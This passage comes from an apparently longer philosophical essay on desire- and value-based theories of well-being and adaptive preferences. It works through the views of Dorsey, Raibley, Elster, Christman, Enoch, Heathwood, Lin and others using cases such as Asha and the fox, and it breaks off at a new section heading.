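Dorsey thinks idealisation has a different job from the one Railton gives it, although this theory may look like Railton's with beliefs in place of desires. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Michigan, Dorsey complains that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked how different its roles can be. Dorsey uses idealised conditions to find out what a person values *now*, whereas a subjectivist might instead replace her actual values with those of an improved version of her. Suppose a waiter can't hear a customer's order because the room is noisy. He could ask her to repeat it somewhere quieter, or ask a gourmet what she ought to have ordered. Dorsey's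 idealisation is like moving to the quieter room.

Both kinds of theory depend on what the person *would* think in conditions she isn't in, but I think they differ in which conditions a theorist can justify. Railton's adviser has unlimited powers of thought. If Asha would find chess worth a lifetime's devotion given such powers, that is a fact about a much cleverer woman, whom Dorsey has no reason to consult. He does have a reason to correct Asha if she dislikes the idea of school because she thinks that teachers still beat their pupils, since what she dislikes is not school as it is. This also gives him the beginnings of an answer to Enoch's challenge that subjectivists have no good motive for idealising.

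In *A Theory of Prudence*, Dorsey (2021) keeps both parts of this view. The book argues that to value something is to believe it is good, and that "only idealized judgments properly characterize a person's actual values". But it denies that a person's good rests on the values she would have if idealised. Kelley's "if and only if" is also somewhat stronger than what the book defends. As Brown points out in *A Plea for Prudence*, the book argues only that nothing is good for a person unless she values it, though Dorsey has some sympathy for the converse. The book also gives extra weight to valued projects that unify a person's activities over her life, so these projects can be better for her than how much she values them would suggest.

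Kelley himself objects to making a person's good depend on her beliefs about it. His example is Felicity, a philosophy professor who became convinced in graduate school that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She went on to have a happy marriage, children who loved her, many friends and great skill at the piano, and she died painlessly at eighty-five. Her beliefs about her good were perfectly coherent, because she didn't believe anything was good for her, and we can suppose no amount of further thought would have changed her mind. Dorsey's view therefore implies that nothing benefited her after graduate school.

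Kelley also imagines Mallory, who came to hold the same view and was later imprisoned and tortured. Dorsey's theory seems to imply that Mallory's life after she adopted this view was no worse for her than Felicity's was for Felicity. A defender of the theory could accept this, but I think it is more plausible that Felicity's philosophical beliefs were a poor guide to what she valued. She loved her children and practised the piano, which didn't fit those beliefs. If so, the example is a stronger objection to looking for coherence only among a person's beliefs than to coherence itself.

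### Feelings, needs and commitments

Jason Raibley (2010) agrees with Dorsey that a person's good depends on her values and not on her desires. In *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, he borrows an example from Derek Parfit. Parfit offers to inject you with a drug that gives you an extremely strong desire each morning for another dose, and promises you ample supplies. The doses are neither pleasant nor painful. If satisfying desires made life go well, and satisfying stronger desires made it go better, you could greatly improve your life by becoming addicted. Raibley thinks this is absurd because nothing you care about is at stake. He is also wary of idealised counterparts, who may differ so much from the actual person that their preferences are not a reliable guide to her good.

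For Raibley, valuing always involves a lasting favourable attitude, such as loving, enjoying or caring about something for its own sake. The person must also identify with this attitude, seeing it as part of who she is and wants to be, and it must guide her decisions. She typically believes the thing is good in some sense, but believing this isn't enough for her to value it. On this account, Felicity could easily have valued her family and her music, so realising those values could have been good for her.

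Even wholehearted values can be bad for people. Someone might identify with a life of solitary work and have reasons for every part of it, even though it leaves him exhausted and lonely. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, addresses such cases by pointing out that consciously held values play only a limited role in human agency. People also have fixed drives, emotional responses they can't readily change, and mental processes they don't control. He argues that a person's values should cohere with these as well. On this view, the solitary worker has a conflict to resolve even if his stated values agree with each other.

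Raibley suggests that a theory based on values is harder to cheat than one based on desires or satisfaction. People can lower their standards or learn to want what they already have, but they find it harder to change what they really care about. This helps with someone who, like the fox, tries to talk herself into contentment. It helps much less with values a person grew up with because nothing else was available, since those values formed without any resistance to overcome.

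Valerie Tiberius develops a related view in *The Reflective Life* (2008), which is about how to choose well and doesn't try to specify the goods everyone should aim for. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tiberius thinks a value commitment is stable, influences what a person does, and is something the person can justify. Stability and justification support each other. A person judges whether a commitment is justified partly by whether it would survive her reflection and how it fits with her other commitments. Tiberius also thinks experience should confirm our values, meaning we should find pursuing them enjoyable or rewarding. The reviewer finds much of this persuasive, but complains that Tiberius never explains coherence in detail and leaves it unclear how far being satisfied with one's life is a feeling and how far a judgement.

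These views make more of Asha's attitudes relevant. If she feels happy whenever her daughter reads aloud and sad when she thinks about the end of her own schooldays, those feelings are evidence about what she values, even if she has never drawn any conclusion from them. Upbringing shapes feelings too, so the evidence is limited, but it may show a conflict that her stated opinions don't.

*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (DesRoches 2020) applies Tiberius's idea to welfare economics. It discusses Joe, who can afford cake or fruit but not both, and whose choice depends on how the cafeteria displays them. His choices don't reveal a stable preference. Daniel Hausman suggests that Joe truly prefers fruit, because he cares about his health and regrets his sugar binges. Infante and colleagues reply that Joe may also care about small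 pleasures and spontaneity, so he might put his health first when he looks in the mirror but still favour cake when he is at the counter.

DesRoches supposes that Joe has a value commitment to his health. It is stable, it comes with positive feelings, and he approves of it on reflection. Joe can adopt a healthy eating plan that fits this commitment and stick to it when the cake tempts him. DesRoches calls this resolute choice, and thinks it better than drinking a litre of water beforehand to dull the craving, which works but is uncomfortable. When Joe follows his plan, his choices express what DesRoches calls values-based preferences. DesRoches treats the satisfaction of such preferences as *evidence* that Joe is better off, but doesn't claim that his well-being consists in it. DesRoches also says that such preferences won't be available for every choice.

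This proposal lets an economist look for commitments Joe actually has, without guessing what an idealised Joe would choose. But it works smoothly because DesRoches gives Joe a commitment to health and no equally serious commitment to spontaneity. If Joe had both, he would have two stable values that he approved of on reflection and might be able to build a coherent plan around either.

### Which way should Asha revise?

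The same difficulty arises in Asha's case once we know more about her. Suppose that in version one she prefers housework and admires learning, but also takes pride in her house and thinks that a grown woman does not belong in a classroom.

| Asha's attitude | How it bears on study for herself |
|---|---|
| She prefers household work to study. | This is the preference in question. |
| She takes pride in her house and in running it well. | It supports the preference, but leaves room for some study. |
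| She thinks a grown woman has no business in a classroom. | It supports the preference. |
| She admires learning and respects the teacher and the nurse. | It conflicts with the preference if she thinks learning enriches the learner. |
| She wants her daughter to stay at school well past twelve. | It conflicts with the preference if her reasons also apply to herself. |

None of this is formally inconsistent, and people can admire mountaineers without wanting to climb. Whether her values conflict depends on her reasons. If she wants her daughter at school only so that the girl can earn more, her reason may not apply to a woman of forty with a household to run. But if she thinks understanding more of the world makes a life better, it is hard to see why that would stop being true at twelve or at forty.

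Suppose this second reason is hers. On Smith's procedure, she would look for a general desire behind her specific ones. A desire that people should develop their minds would explain her admiration, her respect for the teacher and the nurse, and her hopes for her daughter, but it would conflict with her low opinion of study for herself. Little supports that opinion except her view about grown women and classrooms, which she may hold only because she has never seen a woman in one. If she thinks study isn't for her because women like her never get the chance, her reasoning would also conflict with Dorsey's principle of Independence, under which the likelihood of something has no bearing on whether it is better for a person. So coherence favours her giving study a higher place in her own life.

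This may be a fairly small change. Asha can keep her pride in the house and still prefer a life at home with some study to one without any. If she values the household she has spent twenty years building, Dorsey's point about projects also gives her a reason not to abandon it.

But she could also restore coherence by deciding that she had been romantic about learning, that the teacher is no better off for all her books, and that her daughter should come home at twelve. Her values would then be much like those of Asha in version two, whose attitudes already agree. This revision seems worse because she would have to give up more of what she cares about, but we can't establish that by counting attitudes. If her admiration for learning were recent and fairly weak, while her attachment to the house shaped everything she did, giving up the admiration might disturb her values less.

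Asha could resolve the conflict with an even smaller change, by keeping every attitude in the table and adding the belief that study benefits people only when they are young. This would explain why she wants it for her daughter and not for herself. The new belief need not conflict with anything else she believes, so she could hold it coherently for the rest of her life, whether or not it was true.

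### What experience adds to coherence

To test that belief, Asha has to find out what study is like for adults. Full experience, or something close to it, makes her attitudes respond to what the options are actually like, while coherence connects those attitudes with everything else she cares about. Smith and Dorsey both combine the two in some form, though Dorsey's "full consideration" needn't mean living through each alternative. Without experience, a person can build a coherent set of values around a mistake, as someone might organise his whole youth around the riches he expects philosophy to bring him.

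The result can depend on whether a person reconciles her attitudes or gains information first. If Asha reconciles her attitudes before she learns anything more, she may settle on the belief that school is for the young and see no reason to visit one. If she first spends time with women who learned to read well in middle age, that belief will be harder to hold, and her admiration for learning will count in favour of her studying too. A theorist can avoid this problem by requiring the final set of attitudes to be both informed and coherent, however she reached it. But more than one set may meet that requirement.

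Coherence also addresses a question that experience may leave open. Jian distinguishes being motivated to bring something about from liking it when it comes. Someone can want to be a successful lawyer, commit himself to it and work hard for it, and then not enjoy legal work. Experience would show him that he doesn't like the work, but it wouldn't settle how much that should matter to him. He might have become a lawyer to defend his neighbours against eviction and still think this worth a tedious working life. To decide, he would have to weigh his boredom against the other things he cares about.

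Asha might be luckier. Suppose she goes to the evening school for a year, loves it, and still loves running her house as much as ever. She now knows what both are like, so when lessons clash with supper, experiencing either again won't help her much. She will have to work out what each means to her, given her hopes for her daughter, her pride in the house, and the kind of person she wants to be.

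## How a preference was formed

The full experience and coherence tests both depend on what the person would think under better conditions, not on how she came to have the preference. On a historical view, the fox's opinion may lack authority because of how he arrived at it, even if the grapes really are sour.

The Angel in the House, a character from an essay by Virginia Woolf, makes this view attractive. She takes the leg of the chicken, sits in the draught, and always puts other people's wishes before her own. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, points out that the same preferences might seem strange but almost admirable in a man who grew up in a fairly equal society and reached them by reflection. If so, the trouble with the Angel's preferences is how she acquired them, not what she wants.

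### Elster's drives and plans

Elster traces adaptation and character planning to different causes. In adaptation, a drive the person doesn't notice brings her wants into line with what she can get. In character planning, she reshapes her desires to suit a second-order desire, which is a desire about her own desires.

Nobody can observe such a drive directly, so Elster offers some signs of it. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) reports that adaptation usually lowers a person's opinion of what she can't have, whereas planning usually raises her opinion of what she can. Imagine a teenager who finds that she isn't talented enough to be a composer and takes up philosophy. She might decide that music is trivial, or she might go on admiring it while she learns to love philosophy more. Adaptation also tends to change a person's wants more than her situation requires. The teenager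 might stop going to concerts, for example, when she only has to give up composing. Finally, an adapted preference tends to reverse when the options change, as when someone prefers city life only until she moves to the country.

These are only tendencies, and Elster admits that he has no full criterion of an autonomous want. He considers counting wants as autonomous if a person has deliberately chosen, acquired or modified them, but isn't satisfied with this. He ends up treating autonomy as a "mere residual", meaning that autonomous wants are whatever remains after we remove those produced by certain irrational mechanisms. Colburn objects that this is circular, because Elster explains what is wrong with adaptation by saying that it undermines autonomy, but can explain autonomy only as what is left when adaptation and similar processes are absent.

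Saying that adaptation is unconscious doesn't help much either. People don't plan to become hungry or sleepy, yet wanting dinner isn't suspect. Colburn also imagines someone who is always hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more. She is surely planning her character, even though her motive is hunger rather than an ideal of the person she wants to be.

### Endorsing a preference now

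Harry Frankfurt also relies on second-order desires, but his test concerns how a person's desires fit together now. As *Desires and Beliefs* summarises the theory, a desire is someone's own if she wants to have it, wants it to lead her to act, and is satisfied with this second-order desire, meaning she has no higher-order aversion to it. A smoker's craving fails the test if he wishes it didn't move him. A woman's love of music passes if she is glad to have it, whether her parents brought her up on music or she first heard any at sixty.

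Elster and Frankfurt use second-order desires differently. In Elster's character planning, a second-order desire produces the want, whereas Frankfurt requires only that the person approve of the want once she has it. Frankfurt's test is therefore easier to pass, and under it people can come to own the many wants they picked up by accident.

Frankfurt's test is also poor at detecting sour grapes. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, notes that the fox may wish to stop wanting the grapes while he still wants them, and that this wish may help him stop. Afterwards he is at peace with his new preference, so by Frankfurt's test it is as much his own as any other. People's second-order desires can adapt too, so their approval of a preference may be another effect of their circumstances.

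### Would she have resisted?

Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, imagines a woman whose culture taught her that wives should be humble and subservient, however unhappy this makes them. She then moves to a place that offers women many opportunities. Her husband abuses her but tells her she can leave whenever she likes, and she still wants to stay. Elster's reversal sign would not identify her preference as adaptive, because it doesn't change when her options do. But Christman thinks she is unfree, because her upbringing didn't let her reflect on her values in light of reasonable alternatives.

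He proposes that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if four conditions hold:

1. She was in a position to reflect on the process by which the desire developed.
2. She didn't resist that process when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted it if she had attended to it.
3. Her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, unless she autonomously chose to expose herself to it.
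4. Her reflection and the resulting desires are minimally rational, which mainly means that they are free of inconsistency.

The second condition concerns the process that forms a preference, not the resulting preference. Someone might be appalled to learn today that she will fall in love with a particular man next year, but her autonomy depends on whether she would object to how she came to love him.

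The third condition is meant to prevent a regress. If a person had to choose the values by which she judges her upbringing, she would need further values to choose those by, and so on without end. Christman avoids this by requiring only that, at some level, she reflects free of influences that cloud her thinking, such as drugs or emotional stress.

But the answer depends on which values she reflects with. If the subservient wife judges her upbringing by the values it gave her, she may find nothing in it to resist. Christman can reply that such an upbringing inhibits reflection, but then we need to know which upbringings do that. He says his model applies to adults whose childhoods weren't manipulative, and concedes that this assumption is highly artificial. Enoch concludes that, under this test, a woman must count as fully autonomous once her oppression goes deep enough.

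Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, discusses the version of the test in Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), which requires rationality only in reflecting on how a desire developed. Under that version, someone could acquire a desire sensibly and keep it long after it had stopped making sense. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require present rationality too, so the test isn't purely historical.

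L. W. Sumner applies a similar idea to well-being in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He holds that a person's life goes well for her to the extent that she is satisfied with it, provided that her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. A woman who is content with her marriage only because she doesn't know that her husband deceives her fails the information requirement. A person's satisfaction is autonomous only if her upbringing left her able to question her values, including the ones it taught her. Sumner accepts people's own reports unless there is evidence against them, so anyone who doubts that a contented person is doing well has the burden of proof. That burden can be hard to meet, because a woman who can't question what her parents taught her may sound exactly like one who has thought about it and agrees with them.

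### Influences that must stay hidden

Colburn tries to supply the criterion that Elster lacked. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To be autonomous, a person must be disposed to endorse her values on reflection, and that reflection must be independent. He thinks covert influence destroys independence. An influence is covert if it explains a person's commitment only as long as she doesn't know that it does.

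He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema inserts single frames advertising ice cream into a film. During the interval, people want ice cream and would say they want it because it is delicious. If they learn about the frames, they may still want it, but the explanation will change. Either they have some other reason for wanting it, or they now have a craving they would rather not have.

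The fox's opinion depends on ignorance in the same way. He can't sincerely believe that the grapes are sour while recognising that he believes it only because he can't reach them. But someone who wants dinner can know that they want it because their stomach is empty. Colburn adds that adaptation is always covert, whereas character planning never is, because the planner knows what she is trying to do.

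This last claim holds for adaptation as Elster defines it, but not for every preference that a lack of alternatives helps to explain. A fisherman may say that he loves the sea because nobody in his village ever did anything else, and go on loving it. He is hiding nothing from himself, so under the covertness condition his preference is not adaptive, which seems right. But Jayamma, the brick worker, would not have an adaptive preference either if she agreed that she expects low pay because women at the kiln have always had it.

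### Consent and injustice

Enoch considers how injustice affects consent. Consent can turn a theft into a gift, and he thinks it has this power because people need it to direct their own lives. Threats deprive consent of this power. He argues that injustice can also weaken that power by shaping what a person wants, even when nobody threatens her. The "false consciousness" in his title is a Marxist phrase, roughly for ways of thinking that hide people's oppression from them, and he wants liberals to take the idea seriously.

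Enoch first narrows down what counts as adaptation. A teenager with little musical talent who has always ranked composing above philosophy and philosophy above law adapts only if she comes to prefer philosophy even to the composing career she can't have. Choosing philosophy over law isn't adaptation, because she already preferred it. Enoch thinks there is usually something irrational about adapting, because it responds to the pain of wanting the unattainable, and that pain is no evidence that composing is less worthwhile. It would be like believing that the number of stars is even because someone had offered her money to. But he doesn't think this irrationality makes the preference any less her own.

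Enoch's main example of a preference that is less than fully a person's own is a woman's preference to starve herself so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. Even if she endorses this preference wholeheartedly, Enoch sees a problem in how it was formed, because the social order that shaped it violates her rights. He doesn't object to its content, since another woman might make the same sacrifice out of love in a place where nobody expected it of her. On his view, a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice to its holder shaped it in an appropriate way.

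Enoch includes the qualification "in an appropriate way" because of cases like this one. A kidnapper locks someone up for years in a room with little besides a piano, and the prisoner comes to love playing it. The kidnapping is part of the explanation, but its injustice seems incidental to the love of the piano. Enoch admits he can't say exactly what makes the difference. He also allows for degrees, depending on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. A person may be able to make such a preference her own later, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

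On this account, whether the fox's preference is autonomous can depend on why the grapes are out of reach. If they simply grow too high, no injustice has shaped his preference. If he was entitled to them and someone moved them out of reach for their own purposes, his preference is not autonomous, even if his thoughts and feelings are exactly the same in both cases.

Enoch argues that when someone's consent rests on preferences shaped by injustice, the usual autonomy-based reason for respecting it weakens and may disappear. This isn't itself a reason to interfere, and he stresses that interference often fails and that outsiders can easily misjudge a case. He also exempts people who choose the best of a bad set of options. A woman who becomes a man's third wife because her community offers her nothing better may not have adapted her preferences at all. Taking that option away would leave her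 worse off, and her choice doesn't excuse the community for denying her better ones.

Enoch is more doubtful that a preference's history affects how much a person benefits from satisfying it. If preferences are like itches, satisfying them helps however they arose. If they are responses to reasons, their history may matter, but then it is unclear why we shouldn't simply ask what she has reason to want, as an objectivist would. He does think that living autonomously makes a person's life better for her, but that the woman's choice to go hungry doesn't improve her life in this way. So his argument bears mainly on whether others should defer to a preference, and much less on whether satisfying it is good for the person who has it. Dorsey objects that explanations in terms of autonomy make adaptation itself irrelevant.

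Pettigrew offers the counterexample of a gay man in a severely homophobic society who has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He can't overcome the attacks and police intimidation that way, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to value working with them, and he would now choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression produced this preference by removing the option of acting alone, yet it seems odd to deny that the preference is his own. Enoch could reply that the oppression didn't shape the preference in the appropriate way, or that the man has since made it his own. But the first reply has little content until someone explains which ways are appropriate.

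Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's account is circular. A society might bring women up to be moderately altruistic and men to be moderately self-interested, and then give everyone a role that suits them. Whether this society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether satisfying these preferences counts in its favour, but on Enoch's account the standing of the preferences depends on whether the society is oppressive. The problem is less serious where we can identify the injustice independently. If a village sends its boys to school and keeps its girls at home, we can call that unjust without first deciding what the girls' later preferences are worth.

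In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Pettigrew suggests that how a preference was formed matters. Someone may become self-denying as protection, because people who really have the preferences their society demands are less likely to slip up and be punished. Someone else may come to value only productive work because she has only ever read or heard that other lives are worthless. He thinks consent based on either preference is less than fully effective, because the threat of punishment leaves the first person little room to decide for herself and the second has no other ways of thinking to draw on when she decides.

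Pettigrew contrasts them with Holt, who never wanted children but has one to escape social penalties and a partner's pressure. Looking after the child makes Holt pay close attention to what parents do, and imaginative games that once seemed dull come to seem like a way to bond with the child. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective, because Holt's preference came from paying attention to parenting itself.

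This brings the historical view close to the full-experience condition, except that Holt must actually have the experience rather than rely on what an imaginary counterpart would learn from it. But a parent can't give the child back, and so has a strong motive to find the games rewarding. Attention and adaptation could both have shaped the preference, and Holt might be unable to tell how much each contributed.

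### The same history twice

Both versions of Asha left school at twelve because girls there did, and both prefer household work to study. A test based only on history would have to treat them alike. Most of the tests distinguish between them because the results also depend on what she thinks, or would think, about her preference or its origins.

| Test | Asha who admires learning | Asha whose attitudes all agree |
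|---|---|---|
| Does she want to have this preference and act on it? | Perhaps not wholeheartedly, if she sometimes wishes she were more like the teacher. | Yes. |
| Would she have resisted the process that produced it? | Quite possibly, since she wants her daughter to stay at school longer. | Probably not, since she wants the same upbringing for her daughter. |
| Is she informed, and able to question what she grew up with? | She knows little about study, but she does question some of it. | She knows little about study, and it is unclear whether she could question any of it. |
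| Does the explanation for it have to stay hidden from her? | Perhaps, if she thinks that she was never suited to study. | Not if she can say calmly that she has never known another life. |
| Did an injustice to her shape it? | Yes, if it was unjust to end girls' schooling at twelve. | Yes, on the same condition. |

Elster's account doesn't clearly fit either version of Asha, because nothing suggests that she once wanted to study and then stopped. The second version fits his signs of an adaptive preference better, because she calls studying dull and so belittles what she couldn't have. The first version prefers housework without thinking any less of learning.

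The second Asha's preference does better on the tests of endorsement, resistance and covertness, although her circumstances have shaped more of what she cares about. The first Asha's hopes for her daughter are evidence against her own preference, and the second has no such hopes. Sumner's autonomy requirement may favour the first Asha's preference, since she has shown that she can question her upbringing.

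Enoch's test gives the same verdict on both Ashas, and that verdict depends on how long boys in the village stayed at school. If the village was so poor that boys also left at twelve, there may have been no injustice to either Asha. Yet both would know just as little about study, and it would be just as uncertain whether some study would make them better off. Injustice is therefore a plausible reason for caution about Asha's consent, but a much less plausible guide to what is good for her.

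### Causes nobody chose

Singling out adaptive preferences for their history may seem unfair, because nobody chooses the causes of her other preferences either. A girl who loves music because her parents are musicians didn't choose her parents, and she might not have cared about music if she had grown up with the family next door. If having unchosen causes took away a preference's authority, hardly any preference would have authority.

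None of these philosophers thinks a person has to create her own preferences. *Autonomy and Personal History* opens by granting that no one is self-made. Enoch accepts that, on some theories of justice, a great many preferences are less than fully autonomous, but he says this is a worry about politics and not about his theory.

The best reply compares preferences with beliefs. Suppose one person believes it is raining because she sees the rain, and another believes it because a hypnotist put the idea in her head. Neither chose what caused her belief, but only the first person's belief depends on whether it is raining. Similarly, the musicians' daughter has heard and played a great deal of music, and if she had disliked it, she would have had plenty of chances to find out. Her upbringing made music available to her and still left her able to respond to what it is like.

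Asha's upbringing gave her no such opportunity with study. But if this is what distinguishes her from the musicians' daughter, the complaint about her history is mainly that she has had little experience of study, the option she ranks second. A few good years at an evening school would largely answer that complaint, even though they wouldn't change her history before the age of twelve.

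## Counting actual preferences, and the case against idealising

A philosopher can set aside some of a person's desires by asking about experience, coherence and history. A minority of subjectivists would set aside little or nothing. They hold that Asha's life goes well for her to the extent that she gets what she actually wants, whatever an idealised version of her would prefer. Murphy (1999) defended this position in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* at a time when, he observed, defenders of desire theories seemed to have agreed that only idealised desires count.

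### Good satisfactions with bad effects

People want some things that are bad for them, and many philosophers think this refutes any theory that counts actual desires. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, replies that these philosophers overlook the difference between two ways something can be bad for a person. It is bad *all things considered* if her life would be worse with it than without it, and bad *in itself* if it makes her life worse even when everything else in that life stays the same.

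Suppose a thirsty man wants to drink from a river and doesn't know that it is polluted. Drinking will make him ill, so it is bad for him all things considered. To judge whether quenching his thirst is bad in itself, Heathwood compares the life in which he drinks with the life in which he doesn't, but only for the first few minutes, before any illness begins. During those minutes, the man is clearly better off having just had a drink than longing for water with a parched throat.

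Heathwood's theory covers both judgements. On this theory, a person benefits when she gets something she wants for its own sake and is harmed when she fails to get it, in proportion to how strongly she wants it. The value of her life for her is the benefits minus the harms. Illness frustrates many wants, so the life in which the man drinks has the lower total. We can work this out without consulting an informed version of him.

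Heathwood's theory suggests a reply to Elster, though Heathwood doesn't discuss the fox. Suppose the fox wants grapes with a strength of 6. A day of wanting them in vain scores minus 6, a day of not wanting them scores 0, and a day of eating grapes he wants scores 6. Adapting therefore raises his score by 6 a day. But even after he adapts, his exclusion from the vineyard leaves him 6 a day worse off, provided that he would want the grapes if he were eating them. If hardship had permanently ruined his taste for grapes, there would be no such loss.

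Heathwood says something similar about plain and refined tastes. A love of Mozart may do more for someone than a love of background music, because he is less likely to get bored with Mozart and may want to hear it more intensely. But in a footnote Heathwood adds that a person who will never be able to afford concerts is probably better off keeping the plainer taste. By the same reasoning, a girl with no chance of schooling may be better off not wanting it, though not having the chance may also make her much worse off.

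Heathwood gives little weight to how a desire began. In one of his examples, late-night advertising makes someone want a vacuum-powered haircutting device. If he no longer wants it when it arrives, getting it does him no good, because Heathwood counts a desire as satisfied only while the person still has that desire. If he broke his budget to buy it, getting it may be bad for him all things considered. But if he is glad to have it and stays glad, Heathwood thinks he is better off, however pushy the advertising was. Heathwood can make sense of an "inauthentic" desire only as one that conflicts with many of the person's other desires. On that test, the first Asha's preference for housework is more suspect than the second's, because only the first Asha admires learning.

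### Wanting something and being attracted to it

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, does accept one restriction. People can want something in the thin sense that they are disposed to act to get it, or in the richer sense that it genuinely attracts them. He thinks only desires in the richer sense matter to well-being.

In one of Heathwood's cases, you and a friend both badly want the last slice of a pizza, but you say you are full and let your friend have it. You crave it all evening, yet you wouldn't change your decision, because you think it was right and selfless. A simple desire theory seems to imply that you acted in your own interest, since you did what you most wanted. Heathwood thinks it was obviously a sacrifice, and that the way people want things for the sake of an ideal explains why.

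Heathwood also imagines a smoker who quits, spends a miserable month resisting cigarettes, then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. At every moment of that month the smoker did what he most wanted, which was not to smoke, but it was still a bad month. An idealising theorist could say that he wouldn't have wanted to abstain if he had known he was about to die. Heathwood would exclude the desire to abstain because of the kind of desire it is, whether or not it rested on a mistake. He expects this distinction between kinds of desire to handle Parfit's drug addict too.

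Heathwood doesn't claim to define either sense strictly, but the distinction is useful for thinking about adaptation. Jayamma, the brick worker, wanted her wage in the thin sense, but nothing in Nussbaum's account suggests that unequal pay attracted her, so her acceptance of it is little evidence that it was good for her. The second Asha is different because running a house does attract her. Excluding mere resignation still leaves likings that deprivation helped to produce. Heathwood doesn't want to exclude these, and says he would count non-autonomous desires along with the rest.

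### What she would want once she had it

Murphy considers two reasons for idealising. One is that a simple desire theory gives the wrong results for desires based on false beliefs, but he thinks the theory can deal with them in a principled way. The other is that a false belief taints any desire it causes, and Murphy sees no reason to accept this. A man might take up gardening because he reads that it cures backache. It doesn't help his back, but by the time he realises this, he loves gardening for its own sake. It would be odd to say that gardening does him less good because a false belief led him to it.

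This helps with the wants people have, but adaptation also leaves people without wants they might have had. If only actual desires count, it can seem that pineapple wouldn't benefit Sobel, who has no desire to taste it.

Eden Lin answers this in "Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize" (2019) by proposing that whether something would be good for a person depends on her attitude to it in the situation where she has it. Sobel will like the pineapple if he eats it, so it will be good for him then, even though he is indifferent to it now. Lin's view does consider a situation that may never arise, but Sobel is an ordinary man eating pineapple in that situation and doesn't need complete information or unlimited powers of thought.

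On Lin's view, if Asha would care for study in a life that included it, she is missing something good even though she doesn't want it now. Sobel's own view would have her compare study with housework after full experience of both. Lin's view doesn't require any one person to have both experiences, but this makes the two lives harder to compare. If Asha would love whichever life she led, each would be good for her in the situation where she led it, and we would still need to know which was better. Heathwood would add up the satisfactions in each life, but nobody knows how to measure Asha's contentment with her house against the contentment she would have felt as a teacher.

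### People who would take more

In "Adaptive Preference" (2007), Harriet Baber questions whether the women in Nussbaum's examples prefer their conditions to better ones, as critics claim. She argues that they are making reasonable trade-offs among poor options and would prefer more if they could have it.

Vasanti fits Baber's reading well. A woman with nowhere else to go may prefer a home with a violent husband to destitution, while ranking a home without violence far above both. If so, a theory based on preferences can easily explain why she is badly off, since she is getting something near the bottom of her own ranking. Nussbaum reports that Vasanti wanted the violence to stop, which is direct evidence for the ranking this reading requires.

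There is less evidence about Jayamma. She would presumably have taken a man's wage if the kiln had offered it, and one could call this a preference for equal pay, but according to Nussbaum she spent no energy wishing for it. If Heathwood is right that a desire must involve attraction, it is doubtful that she had a frustrated desire for equal pay. He could still say that she would have been better off with equal pay, because the extra money would have bought things that she and her children wanted. Unlike Baber's explanation, this one does not rely on how Jayamma would have ranked the wages.

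Stéphane Lemaire makes a more general argument in "Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences" (2021). He accepts that people who adapt to oppression often have less well-being, but argues that subjectivists can explain this by these people's other actual attitudes, without erasing or replacing the adapted ones. A woman who has stopped wanting an education may still want to read her son's letters, understand what the doctor tells her and have some money of her own. If her lack of schooling frustrates these wants, she is worse off by her own standards.

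This is an attractive explanation of what is wrong in the first Asha's case. She admires learning, but her life contains little of it. The explanation also has a practical advantage, because a friend could find out her other attitudes by talking to her, whereas nobody can talk to her idealised counterpart.

The second Asha is harder for Lemaire's approach. She may have a few frustrated wants that schooling would have satisfied, but by stipulation everything she cares about fits the life she leads. The fewer such wants she has, the smaller the loss her actual attitudes can explain, and if she has none, they explain no loss. Lin can still say that Asha is missing something if she would have cared for study once she had it.

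Heathwood could accept that the second Asha is well off and still find her situation regrettable. He stresses that people judge lives by more than well-being, including by achievement and dignity. We might pity someone for what she never had the chance to achieve while believing that she is getting just what she wants. This won't satisfy those who think the second Asha's own well-being is lower.

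### Enoch's watch

Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) challenges those who do idealise. Suppose you want to know the time. You have good reason to charge your watch's battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the watch made it noon by showing noon, a fresh battery couldn't make the reading any more correct.

Enoch thinks that subjectivists are in the second situation. They believe that a person's attitudes make things good for her, rather than track a good that is already there, so it is unclear why they would want to improve her attitudes before consulting them. Enoch thinks subjectivists will get far too many cases wrong if they count actual desires. They will do better if they count idealised ones, but he can find no good reason for idealising that a subjectivist can accept.

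Enoch argues that giving more plausible answers isn't enough to justify idealising, since one could construct many theories that give the right answers. He also considers Lewis's observation that we already trust our desires more once we have fully imagined their objects. Enoch replies that this habit makes sense because people ordinarily take value to be independent of their desires, so the habit doesn't support the theory that desires create value.

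Enoch makes an exception for subjectivists who think that ordinary thought about value is partly confused, and who offer their theory as a replacement that keeps what is worth keeping. He allows that they may have a reason to idealise. Sobel points out that many prominent defenders of idealisation, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, have offered their theories in this spirit. Enoch's conclusion is therefore narrower than it first appears.

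Enoch's dilemma also relies on the claim that actual desires give hopeless results, which Heathwood and Lemaire deny. A subjectivist who agreed with them could accept everything Enoch says about watches and give up idealising. But Heathwood would still have to explain why only some actual desires count. Enoch says that theories with this kind of restriction face exactly the same challenge as idealising theories. Heathwood tries to show that he didn't invent his distinction for this purpose by finding it in other literature. That shows the distinction is real, but it doesn't explain why well-being should depend on attraction. A defender could add that a person gains nothing she cares about from something that doesn't appeal to her.

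### Testing Sobel's reply

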